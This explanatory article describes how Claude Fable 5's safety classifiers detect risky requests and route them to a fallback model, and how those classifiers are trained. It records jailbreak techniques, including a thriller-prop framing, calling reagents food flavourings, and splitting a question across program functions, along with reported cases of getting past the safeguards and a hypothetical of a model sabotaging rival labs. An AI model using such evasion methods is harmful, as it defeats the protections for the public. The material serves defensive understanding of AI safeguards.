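# How Claude Fable 5's safety classifiers hand sensitive requests to Claude Opus 4.8

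## What Fable 5 is and why another model answers some of its requests

Claude Fable 5 is a large language model that the AI company Anthropic released to the public on 9 June 2026. It belongs to what Anthropic calls the Mythos class, a tier of capability above the company's Opus models, and was then the most capable model the company had offered to the public. Separate automated systems, called classifiers, check users' requests. At launch, when a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or a few other topics, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable Anthropic model, answered instead of Fable 5.

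The switch to Opus 4.8 is a small interruption for the user. In June 2026, Fable 5's classifiers caught most questions about biology, so a student who asked how a flu virus gets into a cell would probably have set them off. The app would then have rerun the question on Opus 4.8 in the same conversation, shown a notice that the model had switched, and labeled the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. Constellation Research, a technology analysis firm, quoted this description from Anthropic's help text that month. In its launch announcement, Anthropic also promised to inform users every time. Both the help text and the announcement contradict a report by the news site TechSpot that such queries were "silently routed" to Opus 4.8.

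The switch matters to customers partly because of price. Fable 5 cost twice as much as the Opus models, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), so someone who chose it had a reason to want its answer rather than the cheaper model's. But in Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions ran without a switch.

### One model in two configurations

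On the same day, Anthropic also launched Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the pair, describes them as two configurations with the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine what it can do. Fable 5 has the full set of safeguards and is open to anyone. Mythos 5 went to the partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend critical software, with the cybersecurity safeguards removed. Anthropic also planned to give a small number of biologists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. The launch announcement calls that version Fable 5 in one passage and Mythos 5 in another, so the two names are best read as labels for which safeguards are on.

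The model behind Fable 5 can do whatever Mythos 5 can do. Only the safeguards around it and its own training to decline dangerous requests limit the public's access to those abilities. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 scored about the same as Mythos 5 on tasks where no classifier fired, and about the same as Opus 4.8 on tasks where one did. The gap between those two levels is wide in cybersecurity, where Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests of writing exploits (code that uses a software flaw to break into a system).

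Anthropic announced an earlier model of Fable 5's class, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026 but declined to release it publicly, according to Digital Watch Observatory's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. In the model's system card, Anthropic gave the large increase in capabilities as its reason and limited the model to a defensive cybersecurity programme with selected partners. Simon Willison quoted the company's plans for wider access in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, a post on his software blog. Anthropic wanted users to have Mythos-class models eventually, but first needed safeguards that could "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs", which it would refine on an upcoming Opus model that posed less risk. Willison, who was not among the trusted partners, thought the security risks were credible and the delay was a reasonable trade-off. Fable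 5 arrived nine weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

### The basic vocabulary

A classifier is a program that sorts input into categories, as an email spam filter does. Fable 5's classifiers are AI systems smaller than the main model. They check whether requests and answers fall into a blocked category, and if one does, they stop Fable 5 from responding.

What happens next depends on where the request came from. In a fallback, the system reruns the blocked request on a less capable model, which answers it, as happened with the student's flu question. If no other model answers, the result is a refusal. Fallback is off by default in Anthropic's API, the interface that lets outside software send requests to Fable 5. If the student had used a homework app built on the API, and its developer had not set up a fallback, the app would have received a refusal notice with a category for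 the reason instead of an explanation of viruses.

Classifiers make two kinds of errors. A false positive is a harmless request that the classifier blocks. For example, someone asks what a high reading on a blood test means, and Opus answers instead of Fable. A false negative is a harmful request that the classifier lets through, like a scam email that gets past a spam filter.

Anthropic has used "false positive" in slightly different ways. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the term to cover harmless requests that the company deliberately blocks as a precaution. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor model Fable 5.1 uses it only for uses "the classifier is not intended to block". The difference affects how to read any claim of improvement, because a company could cut false positives in the narrower sense to almost nothing while still deliberately blocking many reasonable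 questions.

The classifiers make more errors because harmful requests often look like harmless ones. Much of the knowledge involved is dual use, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives another example, the blood-pressure drug captopril, which scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make human blood pressure crash. A pharmacologist could ask about either in the same words as someone planning to poison people.

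Uplift is the help a model gives someone towards causing serious harm, beyond what they could get from other sources such as a search engine. Warning against mixing bleach with ammonia gives no uplift, because the warning is on the bottle, but working out why a difficult laboratory procedure keeps failing might give a lot. A weaker model can take over a flagged request because Anthropic is concerned about what Fable 5 can add beyond what people can already get, and Opus 4.8 adds less.

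A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards. For example, a user whose request for a password-stealing program is blocked might ask for the same program as a prop in a thriller. If that worked only for this program, it would be a narrow jailbreak. A universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful tasks, and Anthropic worries most about this kind.

### Three ways to release the model

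In the spring of 2026, Anthropic had a model it considered dangerous in a few fields and useful in most others. The company could withhold the model, release it with few safeguards, or release it early with safeguards broad enough to also catch many harmless requests.

Anthropic had already withheld Mythos Preview from the public, giving access only to a short list of partners. This prevents public misuse better than any classifier can, but it also shuts out everyone who wants the model for programming, financial analysis or other work far from weapons and hacking. Anthropic later estimated that holding Fable 5 back until its safeguards were much further along would have delayed general access by "weeks or months". Outsiders cannot check that estimate, but later events are consistent with it. Anthropic announced a retrained, narrower biology classifier about two months after launch, and even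 then told professional biologists that Fable 5 was not yet usable for their research.

Releasing Fable 5 with few safeguards would have meant using only the classifiers Anthropic had long run, which blocked a narrow selection of questions related to biological weapons. The company's own tests gave it reason not to do this. In one test, reported by Axios, a Mythos model took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a flaw in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. The flaw was already public, so the result is less remarkable as a discovery, but the speed matters because attackers and defenders race each other in the days after a flaw becomes known.

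The biological evidence was less clear-cut. Anthropic treated the model as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who wanted to make known chemical or biological weapons. It concluded that the model fell short of its next threshold, at which a model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In one exercise that weighed heavily, six teams, each pairing a biologist with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the advantage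 of specialist knowledge. The sample was very small and the task was beneficial, but the result still makes it hard to argue that narrow blocks would have been enough. Anthropic concluded that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to catch even requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. It wrote in the system card that it had put robustness and coverage first in order to launch sooner, and it planned to improve precision later. In the month before launch, it also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

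The argument for this choice is that the two kinds of error have very different consequences. A false positive leaves a user with an answer from Opus 4.8, which Anthropic called "a far better experience than an outright refusal", while a false negative in biology could, in the worst case, contribute to a catastrophe. If so, it makes sense to accept many false positives to avoid a few false negatives. How many depends on the kind of question, because blocking harmless questions helps only to the extent that dangerous requests can be disguised as them. Anthropic argues that they can, since capable attackers know how to make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. That is persuasive for virology but much less so for a patient's lab results, and in August Anthropic itself listed lab results among the questions on which users should now see far fewer fallbacks.

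At launch, Anthropic described the safeguards as "still stricter than would be ideal" and expected them to frustrate some users. Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and that some legitimate scientific and security work would go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's headline figure was that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This includes correct blocks as well as mistaken ones, and an average over all users is a poor guide to what biologists experienced, since fallbacks at launch must have been routine for them.

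Even the biologist, though, was little worse off than if Anthropic had withheld Fable 5, since the biologist would then have been using Opus 4.8 anyway. A more precise classifier would have served the biologist better, but Anthropic did not yet have one.

Releasing the model to everyone also puts the public at risk, since anyone can then try to get past its safeguards. The number of fallbacks doesn't measure this risk. Three days after launch, Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the safeguards made Fable 5's risks comparable to those of models already on the market. It was more cautious about biology in the system card, where it rated the risk of catastrophe from new chemical or biological weapons as low, "but higher than for any previous model", with significant uncertainty. Part of this risk would exist even if Anthropic withheld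 the model, since it thought a determined state might steal the weights.

Anthropic released Fable 5, the guarded configuration, to the public but continued to withhold Mythos 5, the less restricted one. Having both configurations let the company give vetted partners the abilities that Fable 5's classifiers block.

### Dates

Fable 5 has changed several times since its release, so statements about how it behaves hold only for a particular period.

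- 7 April 2026: Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and limits it to selected partners.
- 9 June: Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners.
- 12 June: Anthropic suspends both models for all users after the US government imposes export controls on them.
- 1 July: Fable 5 returns to users worldwide, a day after the government lifts the controls.
- 7 August: Anthropic announces a narrower biology classifier for Fable 5.
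- 1 September: The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 appears. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), the company again presents the pair as one model with different levels of safeguards.
- 9 November: Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 follow, on the same plan and at a lower price, with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

The substitute model has also changed. By August, flagged biology requests were going to the newer Claude Opus 5. According to Anthropic's help page for all three Fable versions, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, Opus 5 now also answers flagged requests about chemistry and about building frontier AI models, while Opus 4.8 still answers those about offensive cybersecurity. No substitute model answers requests that try to extract Fable's hidden reasoning.

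## Choosing which requests to block

Anthropic chose four areas in which classifiers would block requests to Fable 5: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (training one model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities), and the development of frontier AI models. Anthropic worries about what users might do with the answers in the first two areas, and mainly about other AI developers in the last two.

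Anthropic's criteria for blocking requests differed greatly between areas. It divided cybersecurity requests finely and meant to allow many of them, but at launch it blocked almost everything in biology. In AI development, it sought to block a small set of specialised tasks.

### Four tiers of cybersecurity requests

In July 2026, after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a detailed list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block. The list has four tiers, from the most clearly dangerous requests to the most clearly harmless.

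| Tier | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware or spyware, evading antivirus software, sabotaging a power or water system | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, stealing or guessing passwords, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better control who has access |
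| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, researching a network from open sources, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs, studying for a security certificate | Allow |

Requests in the prohibited tier help attackers far more than defenders. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays, clearly belongs there. Evading antivirus software and copying data out of a network are harder to classify, because security teams regularly practise both to see whether their alarms work. Anthropic prohibits them anyway, since they can do great harm and are often used in real attacks.

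The high-risk tier covers work that security professionals do every day. A company may hire a penetration tester to break into its own network. The tester guesses passwords, takes over an administrator's account and moves from machine to machine, as a criminal would. The company's permission makes the work legitimate, but a classifier that reads a conversation cannot verify that permission. Anthropic therefore planned to block this tier until it could limit access to people it knew it could trust. Since 6 October 2026, professionals who qualify for Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* have been able to do some of this work on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, though not on Fable.

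Anthropic is not very concerned about the low-risk tier, but it still blocks a large fraction of these requests as a safety margin. The margin catches more harmful requests, along with some harmless ones. Someone who asks for help scanning a public website therefore can't predict whether Fable 5 or an Opus model will answer. Any block in the benign tier is a false positive.

The purpose of a request matters more than its topic. Anthropic counts reverse engineering malware (taking it apart to see how it works) as benign, but debugging malware as prohibited. An analyst who pastes in a password-stealing program and asks what it does should get an answer from Fable 5. If the analyst asks why the program fails to steal passwords, the classifier should block the request, even though the code is the same.

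The cybersecurity classifiers don't cover some online crimes. A phishing email that delivers malware is prohibited, but one that only persuades someone to send money counts as fraud, which is outside their scope. They also don't cover cheating in games, solving captchas or stealing cryptocurrency wallets. Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of these activities and doesn't consider others harmful.

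At launch, Anthropic rejected a narrower design that would have blocked only exploits and malware, because Mythos-class models can also carry out the other steps of an attack, such as scouting a target and moving through its network. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found evidence of this ability before the release. Anthropic reported in the system card that Mythos 5 completed the institute's simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts. It failed to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, and no model completed an attack on a newer simulated company network with basic defences.

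Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in the lower of its two risk levels for cyberattacks, where a model still needs human help to complete large operations. It added the new blocks anyway because the model had scored so well. The cybersecurity classifiers are therefore broad partly as a precaution.

### Why finding a flaw and exploiting it get different treatment

Defenders have to find vulnerabilities, the software flaws that exploits use, before they can fix them. Anthropic accepts the security community's long-held view that finding flaws and reporting them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers, and notes that the US government agrees. But attackers can read the reports, or study a patch to learn what it fixes, and then build an exploit. Anthropic therefore blocks Fable 5 from writing exploits but tries to let it find many kinds of flaws.

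The exception is what Anthropic calls "high-uplift vulnerability finding", which means finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. If several other models can find a flaw, an attacker gains little from asking Fable 5, while a defender who can't ask loses a useful tool. But a flaw that only Fable 5 can find could give an attacker something new. Anthropic especially wants to withhold the very complex flaws that usually only top security experts discover.

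Anthropic's test results support treating requests to develop exploits more strictly than requests to find flaws. The system card compares Mythos 5 without safeguards to Opus 4.8. When asked to reproduce a known flaw from a description, Mythos 5 succeeded on 83.8% of tasks and Opus 4.8 on 78.1%. When asked to find flaws in open-source software without hints, Mythos 5 caused at least a memory-safety crash in 80.0% of targets and Opus 4.8 in 61.5%. The gap was far wider for developing exploits. Mythos 5 turned crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits in 88.4% of trials, and Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8%.

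So, at least on these tests, most of the extra help Fable 5 could give an attacker is in exploiting flaws. The Firefox test left out some of the browser's defences, so the model would break into a real browser less than 88.4% of the time. The tests of finding flaws also provide little evidence about the rare, complex flaws that Anthropic most wants to block the model from finding.

The rule is hard to apply because the person asking often doesn't know what the model will find. When a developer submits 10,000 lines of code and asks for security problems, the same request might turn up a common mistake or a flaw that no other model could have spotted. The classifiers also check answers, but they would still have to judge what other models could have found.

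The line between blocked and allowed requests also moves as other models improve. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. Anthropic would have considered it serious if someone had tricked a model into finding the flaw that month, because no other tool could find it. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same answer would give an attacker nothing new.

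Within days of the launch, Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that other models, including Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, could spot these flaws too, which made the requests low risk by its own test. The company still trained a new classifier to block them, and accepted that the classifier would flag more routine coding and debugging. A user who asks Fable 5 for something other models can already do may therefore get an answer from Opus 4.8 instead.

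### Why Anthropic blocked most of biology and chemistry

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it was no longer sure that its older, narrow filter for questions about biological weapons was enough, because it was concerned about well-resourced groups seeking help with very risky research and because models had become better at real scientific work.

Under Anthropic's safety policy, a model is at level CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It is at CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones.

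A narrow filter works better against known weapons (the CB-1 danger) than against new ones. Known weapons involve known pathogens and chemicals, so Anthropic can describe in advance much of what the classifier should look for. A team developing a new weapon might ask about protein structure, gene delivery or immune responses, as thousands of honest researchers do. Anthropic kept its older classifiers against known weapons and added new, broader ones to restrict what it called "frontier research capabilities in biology".

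### The evidence on biological risk

Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as a CB-1 model, as it had several earlier models. On a test of virology questions with images, the model scored 0.56, while human experts averaged 0.221. It scored 0.77 and 0.91 on two long tasks about acquiring a dangerous virus, where Anthropic considered a score above 0.80 notable. It did worse at designing DNA that could get past the checks of companies that make DNA to order, producing workable designs for only two of ten pathogens. Even Anthropic's low-concern mark required workable designs for all ten.

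The earlier Claude Mythos Preview did about as well on the virology questions and slightly better on one of the long tasks, so these scores don't explain why Anthropic needed new classifiers. Anthropic said it would have treated Mythos 5 as CB-1 by default unless it had found compelling evidence against doing so.

The case for the broader classifiers is that Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be close to, but below, the CB-2 level. Anthropic thought the model could probably speed up expert teams developing new biological weapons and might already replace a world-class expert in a few areas.

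Anthropic's strongest piece of evidence came from the crop-disease exercise, in which two of the three generalist teams beat every specialist team. Expert graders estimated that plans like those the teams produced in 16 hours would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5.

All six teams used the model, though, and Anthropic describes no comparison group that worked without it. The specialists might not have won without AI either, especially if some of the language-model specialists were better than others. The graders also estimated the time saving rather than measuring it. The exercise gives good reason to worry that the model can make up for missing expertise, but it can't show how much.

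Anthropic also tested the model on adeno-associated viruses, or AAVs, which don't cause disease and which gene therapies use to carry DNA into cells. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics supplied 1,000 unpublished variants of an AAV's outer shell, each with a small genetic change. For each variant, the model estimated the chance that the shell would still assemble properly. Anthropic compared the results with those of ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences.

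In its launch announcement, Anthropic reported that Mythos-class models had beaten protein models by biological reasoning alone. It warned that the skill that helps design a gene therapy could also help design a dangerous virus. But in the system card, Anthropic noted that every Claude model it tested from Sonnet 4.6 onward had beaten the protein model ESM-2. That includes Opus 4.8, which Anthropic chose to answer flagged biology requests. Beating ESM-2 therefore can't explain why Opus 4.8 should answer a question that Fable 5 should not.

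Mythos 5 did stand out in runs where Anthropic gave the models public data about another type of AAV, which could mislead them. The other Claude models did worse with this data than with no data or with ESM-2, while Mythos 5's performance stayed steady. Anthropic took this as a sign of better scientific judgement. This result is more relevant to the danger than the comparison with ESM-2, because a team working on something new would often have incomplete or misleading data. Still, whether the shell assembles is the simplest property to predict in this setting, and the test had no human comparison group.

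Experts who probed the model for dangerous abilities described it as the strongest they had evaluated. Several said it did work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant. They also found serious weaknesses: the model rarely came up with new ideas, preferred complicated designs to simple ones that were more likely to work, and sometimes carried out plans after noticing flaws in them. In another exercise, five teams of three used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic had no laboratory evidence on whether the model's biological designs would work.

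The evidence on chemistry is more limited. Expert testers rated the model's help close to a specialist's, and higher than the typical rating in biology. In a separate trial, seven chemists with PhDs used the model and three had only the internet. The group with the model did better, but the model made arithmetic mistakes and couldn't reliably write the notation chemists use for molecules.

These results give more reason to restrict advanced research than to restrict everyday questions. A skilled team could correct the model's mistakes and pick out its good ideas, while a novice might not notice a wrong quantity. None of the results suggests that explaining a blood test to a patient is dangerous.

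### Why the block reached harmless questions

Anthropic blocked everyday questions because it did not yet have a classifier that could reliably separate them from dangerous ones. In its launch-day developer guide, Anthropic described the biology category as covering laboratory methods and molecular mechanisms, which include much of a university biology course. The block was broader in practice, and Anthropic wrote in August that it had intentionally launched Fable 5 with "almost all biology queries blocked".

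Even a better classifier would struggle because scientists also use pathogens and toxins to develop medicines. Live vaccines contain weakened pathogens, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from snake venom. If a classifier had only a question about growing the pathogen or isolating the toxin, it couldn't determine whether the user wanted to treat people or harm them.

Knowing who was asking would help, as it does in cybersecurity, but a respectable laboratory might still be working for a weapons programme. Anthropic cites the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment, which found that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. A state could give its scientists a convincing research project and have them split the dangerous work into ordinary questions.

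Anthropic still blocked research questions about viruses, toxins and the design of molecules after it narrowed the biology classifier in August.

### Distillation

Distillation means training a small AI model on the answers of a large one. It is a normal way for a company to get much of its own large model's ability at a lower cost, but Anthropic objects when other companies do it to Claude without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

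When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic argued that distillation could spread near-frontier abilities, which someone could then release without appropriate safeguards. It repeated the point in September, giving cyberattacks and weapons development as examples. A model that copied Fable 5's abilities would not have its classifiers, so successful distillation could undo much of what the other blocks achieve. Blocking distillation also protects Anthropic's business, since competitors could otherwise use Fable 5 to improve their own models.

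A classifier can't easily recognise distillation from a single question, because the question may be an ordinary one about mathematics or programming. Anthropic therefore also looks for attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Fable 5 works through a problem before it answers, and a record of that work could help train another model. The "reasoning_extraction" category in the June version of *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's documentation for developers, covers requests for the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in its answer.

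Many developers make these requests for harmless reasons, such as checking how the model reached a decision. The November version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warned that a prompt could trigger the block by asking the model to fill in a "scratchpad" before answering or to include a "reasoning" field in its output. Developers can still ask for a short explanation or the evidence behind an answer.

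Anthropic has given conflicting accounts of what happens to these requests. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said requests flagged as distillation would fall back to Opus 4.8. The October version of its help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5 or Fable 5.1*, still listed distillation, including attempts to extract the model's summarised thinking, among the requests that might fall back. By November, Anthropic was telling developers that reasoning extraction had no recommended fallback model and that they should change the prompt instead. On the December help page, Anthropic wrote that such requests "are blocked outright".

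Anthropic most likely changed the rule for its apps in the autumn. Fallback reduces the danger of hacking and biology questions because Opus 4.8 is less capable than Fable 5 in those fields. It was never well suited to distillation, because Opus 4.8's reasoning is also worth copying. The December page mentions only attempts to extract reasoning, so it's unclear from that page what happens to other suspected distillation.

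### Frontier AI development

The launch announcement didn't list AI development among the areas the classifiers covered, but the system card described a safeguard for it. The day after launch, Willison (2026) pointed out in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* that this safeguard worked without notifying the user. Anthropic soon told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would instead visibly fall back to Opus 4.8.

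Anthropic wants to avoid helping other companies build powerful AI systems that pose the same risks as its own but may lack similar safeguards, though it said it was still uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, but a rule does little to stop the developers most willing to break it, so Anthropic added a classifier.

The category is narrow and covers work such as building the systems that prepare and run a model's initial training, spreading that training across many computers, and designing chips for AI. Anthropic expected that the vast majority of AI researchers would never notice it. On the December help page, Anthropic also listed writing low-level software for certain unusual chips.

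Anthropic also worries that a model might deliberately sabotage research at another AI company, where Anthropic would have little chance of noticing. It considered such sabotage unlikely for Mythos 5. The risk is lower still if Fable 5 is less useful for building frontier models, because other AI companies then have less reason to rely on it for that work.

Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the AI research group Fast.ai, argued that Anthropic had the restriction backwards. In a post that Fortune quoted, he proposed that the lab with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else should be free to. Others could then catch up without the frontier advancing. Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, used Mythos 5 extensively for research before the launch.

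Howard's proposal would do more to slow the leading company, but it would also help developers with weak safeguards catch up, which is what Anthropic fears. Yet the classifier restricts careful developers as well as careless ones. Anthropic's June documentation described the category to developers simply as a restriction on helping to build "competing AI models" under its commercial terms, so the commercial motive is hard to separate from the safety one.

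The evidence of danger is also weaker here than in cybersecurity or biology. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers, especially the senior ones, and that AI had not yet caused a sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress. A model that does neither could still speed up a competitor's work, but Anthropic did not publish a test of how much Fable 5 would.

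### Five requests in June 2026

Five invented requests show how the rules work together. Fable 5 was available for only about three days in June, and Anthropic published the four cybersecurity tiers a few weeks later. Applying the tiers to June therefore assumes that Anthropic had the same aims at launch.

When the administrator of a small company's website asks how to patch a flaw in its server software, the use is benign and Fable 5 should answer. If Opus 4.8 answers instead, the classifier has made a mistake. Such mistakes probably became more common in July, when Anthropic introduced the classifier that flags more routine coding.

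The same administrator asks for a script to scan the company's public servers for open ports, the numbered channels through which a computer accepts connections. The request falls in the low-risk dual-use tier, since an attacker looking for a way in might run the same scan. Under Anthropic's policy, Fable 5 might have answered, or the classifier might have sent the request to Opus 4.8 as part of the safety margin. Opus 4.8 should then have helped, because the cybersecurity blocks on Opus models cover only the two more dangerous tiers.

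A penetration tester asks for a working exploit for a browser flaw and explains that a client has approved the test. This is high-risk dual use, so the classifier should block the request despite the explanation. The request would then go to Opus 4.8, which might not answer it either. According to Anthropic's July help page *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, those models also block exploit requests unless the user has joined the verification programme. A request for ransomware would be blocked even if the tester had joined.

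Suppose a patient pastes in a blood test and asks why the iron level is high. The question is harmless, and the cybersecurity tiers don't apply to it. But in June it would probably have gone to Opus 4.8, because Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology requests. After the August update, Fable 5 should usually answer it itself.

If a gene-therapy researcher had asked Fable 5 in June how to change the shell of an adeno-associated virus (AAV) so that it reaches muscle cells more easily, the classifier should have sent the request to Opus 4.8. The same request should still have triggered the classifier after August, because Anthropic continued to block requests to design molecules. If the researcher had asked how to make a dangerous virus spread more easily, Opus 4.8 should not have answered either, because Anthropic runs its older classifiers against biological weapons on all its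 recent frontier models, including Opus 4.8.

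## Detecting the requests and setting the threshold

To apply these rules, Anthropic needs software that detects the requests to block and lets Fable 5 answer the rest. The company has described its cybersecurity detector in some detail and its biology detector in much less. The method comes from research it published in 2025 and revised in 2026 on blocking questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

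### The cybersecurity detector

Fable 5 handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which it uses to determine the next token. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input instead of the text.

In the system card, Anthropic describes a two-stage detector. A probe screens all of Fable 5's traffic. When it flags something as suspicious, the conversation goes to a separate language model trained as a classifier. Their combined results determine whether the system blocks the conversation.

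Suppose a developer asks Fable 5 to tidy up the checkout page of an online shop. The probe's score stays low, and the language-model classifier never runs. The developer then asks why the login page lets some people in with the wrong password. That might raise the probe's score enough to trigger the classifier, which should classify the question as ordinary debugging and let Fable 5 answer. If the developer next asks for a program that uses the flaw to log in as other customers, both scores should be high and the system should block the request.

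A flag from the probe only triggers a closer check, so the probe can flag far more requests than Anthropic wants to block. The developer in the example would probably never know that the question about passwords was checked twice.

To train the cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic began with exchanges that broke its rules, though it doesn't say where they came from. It then altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. Automated red-teamers, AI systems that attack a safeguard to find its weaknesses, produced more attacks, which Anthropic added to the training data over repeated rounds.

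Anthropic gave extra weight to long agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools such as a command line, because it reasoned that these tasks make widespread abuse possible. Someone who gets a single answer about hacking still has to do the hacking, but an agent can carry out the attack for them on one target after another.

Long tasks are also harder to judge, because many of the steps in an attack are routine work for administrators, such as listing files or reading a configuration. In one test of writing exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns. At launch, Anthropic reported that the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on its cyber evaluations, so the model was probably still doing groundwork in those early turns. Nobody was trying to evade the safeguards in these tests.

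### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic modelled this detector on its constitutional classifiers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. It starts from a constitution, a written list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. For chemical weapons, the researchers allowed explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, but blocked help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Anthropic's blog post about the work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

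The researchers then had a language model write the training examples. This model had not been given the usual training to decline harmful requests, so it would write forbidden questions and answer them. The researchers translated and paraphrased the results and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also invented new attacks from descriptions of old ones. To keep the classifiers from blocking too much, the researchers added harmless questions that contractors had collected.

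This method lets Anthropic respond quickly to a new danger by adding a rule, generating examples and retraining the classifier, without waiting for examples from real attackers. The list of allowed content is as important as the list of forbidden content, because a classifier trained only on dangerous chemistry may flag all chemistry as dangerous.

The 2025 system used separate classifiers for the user's request and the model's answer. The answer classifier estimated at every token whether the complete answer would be harmful, so it could stop an answer partway through. Stopping an answer also depends on the surrounding software. During testing, one apparent success in getting past the system came from a software fault that sent participants up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

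An early prototype refused far too many harmless requests because the researchers had put resistance to attack first. In the improved version, the share of test jailbreaks that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, which wasn't statistically significant. The computation required rose by 23.7%. Anthropic also put resistance to attack first with Fable 5.

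### Reading both sides of a conversation

Attackers could get around classifiers that checked requests and answers separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who told the model to refer to chemical reagents as food flavourings, so that the answer looked like cookery to a classifier that didn't have access to the request. Other attackers got a forbidden question past the request classifier by splitting it across the functions of a computer program and asking the model to put it back together.

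The researchers replaced the pair with one exchange classifier, which reads the request together with the answer as the model writes it. This cut the rate of serious vulnerabilities by more than half but used 50% more computing power. To save money, they put a smaller classifier in front, which passed about a tenth of traffic to the larger one. Finally, they replaced the small classifier with a probe.

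A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. This takes very little extra computation because the main model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues give Google's open Gemma 3 models as an example. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many.

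Training the probe is harder than running it because each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. Two conversations may open with the same question about fertiliser before one turns to making bombs and the other to growing tomatoes. Ordinary training would push the probe towards giving the shared opening a 50% chance of being harmful, even though it is harmless.

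The researchers solved this by weighting the tokens. The weight of an error at a token is proportional to exp(*z*), where *z* is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens. A token with a score of 2 counts about 55 times as much as one with a score of −2. Training largely ignores the harmless-looking opening and heavily penalises a confident alarm in a harmless conversation. The averaging also keeps a single odd word from setting off the alarm.

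For conversations that the probe escalates, the 2026 system computes a final score:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −3. The combined score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, so the classifier's negative score outweighs the probe's mildly positive one. If the probe's score were 6, the combined score would be 1.95, and the system might block the conversation despite the classifier's negative score.

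Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. In the researchers' tests, the two together stopped more attacks than either alone, and more than a pair of language-model classifiers. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which is a good reason not to let it block anything by itself.

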